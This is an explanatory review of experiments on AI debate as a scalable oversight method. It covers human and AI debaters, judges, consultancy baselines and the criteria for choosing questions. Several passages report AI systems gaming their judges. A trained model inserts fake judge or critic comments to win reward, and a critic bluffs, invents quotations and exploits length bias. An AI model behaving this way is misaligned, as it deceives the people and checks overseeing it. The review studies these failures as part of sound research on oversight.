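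The main problem in consultancies is harder to fix, because a judge who doesn't know the story has to guess what the consultant is leaving out. Guessing can work. In one consultancy, about a story in which doctors adapt convicts' bodies to life on other planets, the judge kept asking who went there and why, and eventually realized that the consultant was defending the wrong answer. The researchers call this outcome atypical and expect it to become rarer as experts get better at hiding evidence.

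Michael and colleagues conclude that debate has more room to improve than consultancy. But based on the accuracy figures, judges made only about 25 mistakes in each setting, so 46% of the debates that went wrong is about 11. More skilled honest debaters would use their evidence better, but the researchers acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too.

Some mistakes had little to do with debate. One question asked for the specialities of two doctors in a story. The debater assigned to "blood" and "brain" began by admitting that both answers on offer were wrong, because the story says medicine and surgery. The judge, "deeply confused", chose the other answer, "unknown", which was marked correct. In such cases, the participants were really arguing about what the question's author had been thinking. Because of these cases, and because honest debaters sometimes misread a story, the team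 did not adopt Irving and colleagues' proposal that judges automatically rule against anyone they catch lying. Judges usually ruled against liars anyway, but at least one honest debater lied on purpose, believing it would help.

### Why did debate help in 2023 but not in 2022?

The 2023 study differed from the earlier ones in almost every respect.

| | Single-turn (2022) | Two-turn (2022) | Live debates (2023) |
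|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 selected freelancers | 19 people who also debated |
| Access to the story | 90 seconds | Five minutes per judgement | Quotations only |
| Arguments | One for each answer | One for each answer, with a reply | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison | Text alone, or text with snippets | Text with snippets | Consultancy |
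| Benefit of debate | None found | None found | 84% against 74% |

Michael and colleagues suggest three explanations. The first is that judges in 2022 could search the story for the answer themselves, and may have learned more from this than from the arguments. In the two-turn study, the selected judges were right about 81% of the time without any arguments when they chose to answer, which left little room for arguments to improve their accuracy. In 2023, judges could rely only on what the debaters told them.

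Being able to ask questions may also have helped judges. In the team's pilot debates without judge questions, judges sometimes misunderstood something basic that nobody corrected, and honest debaters stopped too early because they overestimated how clear their case was. This was only an impression from a pilot, and in the later study *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, judges who could question AI debaters were no more accurate than those who could not.

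The third explanation is that the 2023 debates had no fixed length, so debaters always had to expect another round in which the opponent could expose a lie. Writers in the 2022 study never had to defend an argument after the reply. The number of rounds probably mattered less, since the average debate lasted only 2.7 rounds and the replies in the two-turn study had no visible effect.

The 2023 participants were also more practised. They had competed in debates, judged many sessions, learned the correct answer after each one and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. The 2022 crowdworkers also learned whether they were right, but their accuracy improved by only about four percentage points over time.

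None of the three studies changed one of these features while keeping the others the same, so we can't tell which of them made the difference. The results may not conflict, because the studies also made different comparisons. The 2022 comparisons tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the text and quotations from both sides, while the 2023 comparison tested whether two opposing experts are better than one. The live debates gave judges evidence from both sides and arguments about it, whereas a dishonest consultant could withhold the evidence for the other answer. Snippets from both sides had already helped judges in the single-turn study. The 2023 study had no condition in which judges saw only the two debaters' quotations, which would have shown whether the arguments added anything.

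### How firm is the 2023 result?

The researchers introduced the four settings in stages. They began debates in February 2023, developed the consultancy baseline in June, and added GPT-4 in July. Some participants left and others joined in the meantime, so debates and consultancies had slightly different judges. The main statistical test also assumed that all sessions were independent, although the team held several debates about the same story and sometimes about the same question.

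Michael and colleagues checked whether differences in stories or judges could explain the gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy. Results for the same story varied about as much as results overall, so the choice of stories probably had little influence. They also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences in judges' skill. For a typical judge, its estimates correspond to an accuracy of about 86% in human debates and 75% in human consultancies. The difference remained statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.0487).

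The model controls for who judged, but not for how much practice they had or who the debaters were. According to the researchers, participants were already quite experienced with debates when regular feedback sessions began, but were still learning how to deal with consultants. Some of the gap could come from judges who had not yet learned what to ask. Practice would also have made dishonest consultants better, so it is hard to say which way more practice would have changed the result. The six researchers among the participants also knew what the study was meant to test.

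The study provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues did not find them to be a significant problem, but note that they set up their debates very differently from OpenAI's. A debater with the story at hand can usually refute a false claim by quoting a sentence, which was not possible with the two pipes. The researchers hope that a judge who finds an argument too complex to follow would at least report being unsure, but the judges were overconfident when they reported confidence above 90%, which makes this less certain.

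In the later talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael repeated the caveat that the result came from a single domain. Bowman (2023), who worked on all three studies, called the 84% accuracy "good but not perfect" in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He thought that after many months of intensive work there might be few easy gains left on these questions, and that a proper test needed harder questions.

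The student debaters may never have found the best dishonest strategy, or may have given up too easily. Irving and Askell had foreseen this limitation, which matters most for the original purpose. Michael and colleagues could not settle whether it affected their results by rereading their transcripts, because they would have had to invent a better lie for each debate, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it.

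## Do the findings hold when AI systems do the debating?

Michael and colleagues could not tell what would happen with more skilful liars. Their effect is easier to test with AI debaters, because researchers can select or train them to be more persuasive and run far more debates than they could with human debaters. AI systems differ from human experts in many ways, so their debates are mainly useful for checking patterns that the human debates suggested, such as debate's advantage over consultancy.

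### Human judges and AI debaters

When GPT-4 did the arguing in 2023, debate had no advantage over consultancy. A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found a clear advantage with the newer GPT-4 Turbo. Khan and colleagues again used hard QuALITY questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model picked the one it rated most likely to persuade the judge, a method called best-of-N sampling. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds, and judges again read the same amount in both.

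The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. They did not select for accuracy because nobody would know the right answers when supervising a more capable system. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy matches the one found with human experts in 2023.

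The researchers were surprised that judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read a finished transcript, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards what they are unsure about. Well-trained judges may need to ask fewer questions than confused ones.

The judges' confidence was more reliable than in 2023. They tended to be underconfident after debates. When the researchers excluded verdicts on finished transcripts that judges gave with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on these was 94%. The mistakes still looked similar to earlier ones. When judges erred in debates, the honest debater had usually chosen weak quotations. In consultancies, the judge had usually failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key passage.

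The judges in these studies had no prior opinions about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested people who did have opinions, using 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Rahman and colleagues selected 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. The judges gave a verdict, questioned one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds, and gave a second verdict. GPT-4o could cite scientific sources.

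Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics it was only 4.7 points higher, which was not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The groups differed because consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised that of sceptics from 59.3% to 64.3%. Mainstream judges kept a correct answer only 39.5% of the time when a consultant argued against it.

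Judges who began at least 70% confident in a wrong answer corrected it less often in debates (a third of the time) than in consultancies (42%). This difference could be due to chance, but it fits Irving and Askell's worry about biased judges.

Carro and colleagues wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each of ten developments in science and technology. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no hidden text to rely on, argued for three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant judged only one session, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

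Accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% after it, but barely changed with consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The rise after debate was statistically significant, but accuracy started below 50%, so a debate that only confused everyone into guessing would also have raised it to about 50%. The 7.6 points above 50% are therefore more informative than the full rise. The five experiments with people averaged about a hundred participants each, and in groups of this size a nine-point gap between the final accuracies for debate and consultancy could easily be chance.

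Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that carries over, but the change was far from statistically significant. When they combined several people's verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate therefore beat consultancy in all three studies, but final accuracy fell from 88% when judges had verified quotations from a story to 58% when they had to understand an unfamiliar subject. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that the type of expertise gap caused this drop, but it would be expected if judges rely heavily on quotations to reach the right answer.

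### Do better debaters make judges more accurate?

After comparing GPT-4 with people, Michael and colleagues guessed that skill makes debate more useful and consultancy more dangerous. Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament between 20 AI debaters of varying skill, judged by GPT-4 Turbo and rated with the Elo system used in chess. Better debaters gained more from defending the correct answer. When copies of the same debater faced each other, the judge was right more often if the debater had a high rating. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

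The guess also held when researchers trained the debaters rather than selecting their best arguments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model on debates against itself about QuALITY stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on verdicts from earlier debate studies. Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a consultant made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training, while the consultant mostly repeated its earlier quotations.

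Arnesen and colleagues also tested "double consultancy", which the 2023 study did not. In this setup, the judge reads arguments for both answers, but neither expert has seen the other's. If debate works because experts expose each other's mistakes, it should do much better than double consultancy. The table shows the AI judge's accuracy.

| What the judge considers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
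| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged together | 75% |
| Two debaters who can answer each other | 77% |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine points, and by seven when the experts could not respond to each other. The judge was also just as accurate after single-turn debates, which left no room for replies. So most of the benefit seems to come from having evidence for both answers side by side. This agrees with Parrish and colleagues' finding that replies had little effect on human judges. But a small model may just be bad at refuting, and replies from better debaters might help the judge more.

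The assigned answers in consultancy have also drawn criticism. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an alternative called open consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend. An AI system that usually answers correctly will then usually defend the correct answer, which makes open consultancy a harder baseline for debate to beat.

### Is there a minimum ability for judges?

Irving and Askell suspected that debate only helps judges above some level of ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with AI judges. In its experiments, one AI system, the proposer, solves a problem, and a second copy acts as critic and says whether it agrees. A weaker model, which can see the whole problem, then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer explains its solution without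 a critic.

The table shows how much accuracy debate added over this baseline. It also gives the judge's own success rate on the coding and logic problems, taken from their earlier paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

| Problems | Debaters | Judge | Judge's success rate alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 10.8 |
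| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | 1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | 0.6 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | – | 5.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | – | 2.5 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | – | 1.5 |

The three gains of 1.5 points or less were not statistically significant. Two of them were for the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B. On the maths problems, this judge did worse after a full debate (0.575) than when it saw only the solution (0.625), on a scale where 1 is perfect and errors about right and wrong solutions count equally.

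If a judge needs some minimum ability to benefit from debate, it is not simply the ability to solve the problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one logic puzzle in eight by itself but gained a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved most of the coding problems and gained almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues think the critic must be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They found that gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts on code it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one.

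But even the judges that gained from debate may have relied heavily on the critic. For Qwen3.5-35B on code, recall (roughly, the share of solutions it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues concede that much of this looks like rubber-stamping the critic's answer. Such a judge does well only when the critic is honest and competent, but debate is supposed to work without relying on the critic's honesty or competence.

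A commenter who had worked on earlier debate studies made a related objection. Because the critic was free to agree with the proposer, the commenter thought the setup was more like a grader with some help than a debate between opponents. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format was not adversarial and said they wanted to test adversarial formats too. They had also tested only a few pairs of models, always from the same family, so a critic and a judge might miss the same errors.

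Carro and colleagues found no simple threshold either. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Both models knew far more about the topics beforehand than the human participants, who gained more from debate.

### Does training teach debaters to exploit the judge?

Training AI debaters to win can lead to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. Experiments with human debaters can barely test for this, because people hold too few debates to find a judge's weaknesses by trial and error.

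*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate between AI systems on competition mathematics at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. One copy of the trained model, Alice, proposed a solution. In the debate version, another copy, Bob, criticised it, and the judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

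Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge or a critic and declared her solution correct. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy rose more slowly but reached a slightly higher peak and held steady.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
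|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge and training with the correct answers. The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues consider the steadiness more important. On tasks where nobody knows the correct answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and so would not know when to stop training.

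Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials with no word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers had to limit him to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, he used bold type and emphatic language, and raised trivial objections to the wording of problems. Telling him to confirm correct solutions made no difference in the end, because he earned a reward only when the judge rejected Alice's answer. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also describe a similar project in which the proposer became more accurate while its critic persuaded the judge with spurious objections.

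In a summary also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is not necessarily a failure. They compare Bob, the critic, to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case regardless of the truth. Developers would discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's solutions, so the test is whether his attacks push her towards correct ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton still see his tricks as a problem, because the word limit that contains them may also stop him from explaining a subtle mistake.

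This is a weaker goal than the one in OpenAI's human debates, where the honest debater was supposed to win so that the judge reached the right verdict. Training can improve Alice even if Bob wins some debates by lying. So the result supports debate as a way of training AI systems, but provides less evidence about whether a person can trust the outcome of a particular debate.

Kenton and colleagues also made the judge weaker by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and bluffed about errors, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, although she used her replies partly to answer Bob forcefully in capital letters. Her accuracy came close to what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. With the stronger judge, her reply had added nothing. Replies may matter most when the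 judge cannot check the critic, which could explain why they seemed useless in other studies.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training at all. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting from many responses rather than changing the model. For each of 28 problems in coding, visual puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. On coding problems, picking the solutions that a weaker judge preferred lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. But picking the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. A reply from the proposer raised accuracy further on the coding problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

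Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the critic. In their early trials, using a critic that had not trained alongside Alice worked no better than using none. The two results may be compatible, since selecting among 50 responses puts much less pressure on a judge's weaknesses than a long training run does. Arcadia Alignment note that a trained critic might only become useful under more pressure. If so, debates between people who have practised for a few months may also be weak evidence of how debaters behave after long training.

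### Where the comparison with people breaks down

AI judges are not a good substitute for laypeople, because they can be more capable in some ways and easier to fool in others. A layperson might find Bob's capital letters ridiculous but fail to follow algebra that an AI judge checks easily. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, AI judges were right in 76% of debates and people in 88%. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and debaters were also similar in design and training, which may not be true of people and a superhuman system.

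Researchers can check answers in mathematics and code, which makes these subjects convenient for measuring accuracy but also changes the judge's task. In the Google DeepMind study, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, even if her reasoning was not. A judge who found a mistake in her reasoning might therefore still have to solve the whole problem, although debate was meant to reduce a dispute to one small claim. Questions of value or research strategy may have no agreed answer to compare the verdict with, and a plausible argument may be harder to tell from a sound one.

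Another test came closer to the problem faced by OpenAI's honest debaters. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train Bob in two ways. He learned to recognise whether a solution was correct when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect this was because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too inconsistent, not because the argument contained a flaw nobody could find.

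None of these studies was designed to produce obfuscated arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explicitly leaves the problem aside, and Arnesen and colleagues say that stronger debaters might still find such arguments. The positive results about stories also depend on software that verifies quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which their answer is correct. They suggest that debates about physics could rely on experimental data instead. For the two pipes, an experiment could show how far the water squirts, but not which step of the dishonest debater's argument is wrong.

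## Which judges, questions and standards of success make such experiments informative?

Judges' accuracy, whether high or low, is a poor measure of how well debate works if the judges are guessing or the question has two defensible answers. OpenAI's researchers learned this largely by trial and error, and by the end of 2020 they had changed how they chose judges and questions and what they would count as a success.

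### From crowdworkers to screened judges

Barnes and colleagues first planned to show finished debate transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They wanted to compare the workers' accuracy after a debate with accuracy before reading anything about the question. They also planned a baseline that was harder to beat, accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might support the right or the wrong answer. But Mechanical Turk workers try to finish each task as fast as possible, and the researchers worried that they would not get good data even if they screened for clever workers. A wrong verdict from someone who only skimmed the transcript doesn't show that the dishonest debater was persuasive.

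The team next tried more capable judges, who spent about an hour on each debate. The debates were still unreliable, and inattention could hardly explain why. From then on, the researchers tested new rules mostly among themselves so that they could change a rule and try again quickly.

However, people who have discussed floating ice for weeks are no longer laypeople on that subject. In 2020, the team used judges from Positly, a service that recruits participants for online studies. These judges' verdicts were poor too, which Barnes and Christiano attributed at least partly to inattention and weak critical reasoning. They therefore introduced a short screening test. Candidates had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one physics problem wrong, even though the physics problems were much easier than the debate puzzles.

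The reasoning questions screen out people who couldn't follow even a sound argument. If each had four possible answers, someone clicking at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of passing. The physics quiz excludes people who know too much, because a judge who can solve the iceberg puzzle alone will pick the right answer whatever the debaters say. One mistake on the quiz is weak evidence of ignorance, since a candidate could get a question about optics wrong and still understand buoyancy. Asking judges for their answer to the puzzle before the debate would be a more direct check.

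Because of screening, the results also show only whether debate helps careful reasoners who don't know the subject, rather than people in general. This may be enough for supervising AI systems, because developers can choose their judges. One commenter on the 2019 writeup argued that the method would be usable even if only a small group of people could judge debates.

The judges in the 2023 study learned from seeing the correct answer after every debate. Nobody could give such feedback on questions beyond human knowledge, and Michael and colleagues note that people supervising a real system may not get it.

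### Six criteria for a question

By the end of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had six criteria for a good debate question. These criteria overlap with those Irving and Askell had proposed, but several came from questions that had failed.

| Criterion | Reason |
|---|---|
| Capable, attentive judges often get it wrong, while the debaters reliably get it right | Otherwise nobody can tell whether debate is working |
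| The experimenters can understand it fairly well | They need to follow which claims are correct and how they support each other |
| No simple argument settles it | The team wanted problems that require several strands of reasoning |
| It needs little formal mathematics | The team was already fairly confident that debate works there |
| The debaters know the answer from understanding the problem, not only from observation | A debater who has merely seen what happens has no explanation to defend |
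| Anyone who understands the problem can see that one answer is right | Otherwise the "dishonest" debater may have a good case |

The criterion about understanding came from a question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos show exactly what the slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. An honest debater would therefore have had the right answer without a convincing argument for it. Barnes and colleagues did not expect debate to work in such cases, so they would have learned nothing from a failure.

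Several other questions looked promising until someone tried to write the dishonest argument. The team then noticed that each question was ambiguous and that they could make a fairly reasonable case for another answer. Future experimenters could easily repeat this check by having someone argue seriously for the wrong answer before any judge sees the question.

The criteria partly conflict, because a puzzle that confuses clever judges may also confuse the experimenters. Barnes and colleagues therefore gave themselves time to study the answer. They generally looked for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", because the cause of a failure is easier to find when the question is easy.

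Careful selection did not remove every ambiguity, and Barnes and Christiano thought that even a long explanation of a puzzle would leave some. They regarded disputes about wording as mostly a side effect of the experiment and left them to the question-definer, who doesn't know the answer and so can't give it away by allowing or ruling out certain simplifications.

The studies at New York University had no question-definer, so when a question about a story was flawed, judges and debaters had to guess what the question's writer meant. Michael and colleagues point out that when an AI system answers real users, the meaning of a question depends instead on the user's situation and reasons for asking. Debaters might have to ask about these before committing to an answer. They might also try to talk the user into a version of the question that leads to an answer against the user's interests. A question-definer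 who never sees the debate is harder to influence in this way.

### What physics and story questions can each show

Barnes and colleagues preferred physics for its unfamiliar concepts, but stories are more practical for large experiments because judges start each new story knowing nothing about it. A judge who has followed three debates about buoyancy is less of a layperson in the fourth. Michael and colleagues mention this as an obstacle to collecting many verdicts outside reading comprehension. With physics puzzles, a team soon needs new judges or new topics.

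Questions about stories are a poor test of whether debate can convey knowledge that is hard to put into words. In the 2023 debates, a few quotations were usually enough to settle a question. Michael and colleagues doubt that quotations could convey an expert's intuition or a native speaker's feel for a language, which come from very many examples.

A good result with stories therefore shows that judges can use evidence chosen by two opponents, but it doesn't show much about whether they can follow an expert's reasoning. Physics puzzles test this, but there are so few of them that one badly chosen puzzle can distort the result.

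### Judging an argument piece by piece

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran experiments in which each judge saw even less of the text. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes one in which a judge chose between two answers about a music review but could read only 650 characters in total. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. As in the later story debates, nobody could falsify a quotation.

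The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question became a new task of the same kind, in which a different judge chose between the two experts' answers and could ask further questions. This continued until a judge could decide without asking anything.

The number of tasks grew quickly. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for over two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought then had the two experts agree on one path to explore and accept each other's answers on the others. This is similar to the recursion in OpenAI's debates.

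Ought had hoped that participants would discover good strategies for questioning the experts just by trying to win. Instead, many of their strategies were specific to these rules or to music reviews. Ought concluded that a few people should work on strategies full time. It also began giving the same piece of work to several people, so that one person's misreading would not let the malicious expert win. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

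Ought (2020) tried a simpler version in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against each step. Every judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

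The table shows the results for the claim alone, the claim with quotations, and the full argument with smaller claims in between.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of the full argument each | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures are probably too favourable. To combine the judges' estimates, Ought had to decide how much weight to give the most sceptical judge and how high an estimate had to be to pass. It chose these settings after seeing the data, separately for each row. Three other settings for the full argument gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment also wrote the claims and the arguments for them.

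The rule that every step must pass helps explain why most true claims failed. Full arguments averaged about four steps. If judges accept a valid step 90% of the time, a sound argument with four steps passes only 66% of the time, and one with twenty steps only 12%. Breaking an argument into steps makes each judgement easier, but wrongly rejecting a single step is enough to fail the whole argument. Ought's judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

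The rules for rebuttals led to one mistake. The false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world although China had banned the film. The supporting claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic approach to history. Judges didn't notice that the conclusion didn't follow from the supporting claims, and the second expert couldn't point this out because they could only quote the review. OpenAI's debaters could have objected to the structure of the argument.

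### Ninety per cent, or better than a baseline?

OpenAI wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes reading the debate and deciding. Barnes and colleagues also wanted the experimenters and participants to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. That feeling is harder to measure than accuracy, which gives quick feedback on a new rule. If judges are right 90% of the time, they will make three or more mistakes in ten debates only about 7% of the time, so a team that sees three mistakes has good reason to change the rules.

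| True accuracy | Chance of at least three mistakes in ten debates |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 50% | 95% |

Ten debates are usually enough to expose a method that leaves judges guessing, but a method with 80% accuracy will pass two times out of three. Showing that a method meets the target takes many more debates. By the usual 5% standard, a team would need 29 correct verdicts in a row to rule out a true accuracy of 90% or less. Even judges who are right 95% of the time would manage this in fewer than a quarter of attempts.

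Comparisons with a baseline need even larger samples when the difference is small. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges were 84% accurate with debate and 74% accurate with consultancy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, a team would need roughly 256 debates and 256 consultancies. The study had 154 and 96, which gave it only about an even chance. Collecting the data for all four of its settings took from February to August, which is too slow for a team that wants to test a new rule every week.

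In 2025, Barnes argued that experiments should use well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and should test whether those judges reach the correct answer very reliably. She objected to looking for a statistically significant gain over a baseline because that takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving replied that he had recently made a similar point to Pfau, saying that a high standard set Barnes's experiments apart from some of the later ones. He wanted Barnes and Pfau to discuss the design in detail because he thought it would determine how much researchers could learn from new experiments with people. Depth matters especially for obfuscated arguments, which are unlikely to come up in a short exchange about a story.

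But high accuracy alone does not show that debate helped. In the two-turn study of 2022, selected judges who saw no arguments were right about 81% of the time when they chose to answer. If debate had raised this to 90%, it would have met OpenAI's target while adding only about nine points. The difficulty of the target also depends on the questions. Michael and colleagues estimated that flawed questions limited their judges to about 92.5%, so an accuracy above 90% would have been close to the maximum on their stories but not on well-chosen physics puzzles.

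The high standard is therefore better for finding faults in the rules, but showing that debate helps judges requires a baseline. Using both is also easier than the figure of 256 suggests, because it takes few debates to detect a large difference. If debate reached 95% and consultancy stayed at 74%, about 43 sessions of each would be enough. A team could first use the high standard to improve its rules, and run the comparison with a baseline only once the rules seemed to work.

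### Is consultancy a fair baseline?

Making consultants defend the wrong answer half the time has a large effect on the result. In the 2023 study, judges were right about 88% of the time with honest consultants and 60% of the time with dishonest ones. If nine out of ten consultants had been honest and judges had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 85%, slightly above the 84% for debate. Judges who believed every consultant would have been right 90% of the time.

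Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that letting the expert choose an answer makes a better baseline if developers train the expert to be as convincing as possible and then use the answer it chooses. If true answers are easier to defend, even a deceptive expert has to choose them to be rewarded. Roger thought this would usually work better than ordinary consultancy, and sometimes better than debate.

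The advantage over debate is clearest when judges are erratic. Suppose judges rate arguments out of 100, and true arguments average 52 and false ones 50, but individual ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 20. In a debate, the true argument gets the higher rating only about 53% of the time. An expert trained on many questions can learn that true arguments get slightly higher ratings on average, and will then always choose the true answer. Roger calls the assumptions somewhat unrealistic, including the assumption that hearing both arguments together doesn't change how convincing either one is.

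One of the researchers who ran the debate and consultancy experiments replied that they had never meant consultancy as a practical method. If one expert were right 90% of the time, judges could do well by deferring, which would make it harder to see how much each method adds. The researcher added that a system trained through debate would learn to choose the answer most likely to win, so open consultancy should be compared with an equally open form of debate. Roger agreed that debate could gain the same benefit from training and accepted ordinary consultancy as a baseline for testing whether debate works as intended.

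Khan, who had worked on debates between AI systems, objected to the assumption that true answers are more convincing. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept it, whichever it was. In a debate, the judge can compare the two. Roger conceded that debate would probably work better for very capable systems, because it often matters how debaters respond to each other's arguments, but he thought that experiments would have to show when this begins to matter.

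Open consultancy is hard to test with human experts. Most people who know the right answer will choose to defend it out of habit, so judges could trust them without supervising them. Experimenters would have to pay experts for being convincing and give them enough practice to discover when a wrong answer pays better. Assigning answers to experts avoids this problem, but it can't show how judges behave when they know that an expert is usually right.

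*Confirmation bias* tested that situation with 192 online participants and a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This gave them no overall advantage but improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a chatbot had done better than either alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had sent the chatbot more than one message. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from answering when participants knew the answer and deferring to the chatbot otherwise. This involves no evaluation of arguments, so the researchers recommend checking whether a method does better than simple deference.

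### Why weak liars make a method look good

None of these baselines helps if the dishonest experts are bad at lying. Weak liars raise the judges' accuracy in debates, which can make poor rules look sound. They also raise the baseline accuracy in consultancies, which can hide an advantage that debate would have against better liars, as may have happened with GPT-4 in 2023.

Average accuracy can also hide an effective dishonest strategy. Suppose judges are right 95% of the time against four in five dishonest debaters, but only 70% of the time against the other fifth, who have found a better way to mislead. The average is 90%, which just about reaches OpenAI's target. But training rewards winning, so AI debaters would move towards the better strategy, and accuracy could fall to 70%. Researchers should therefore also report results against the most successful dishonest debaters.

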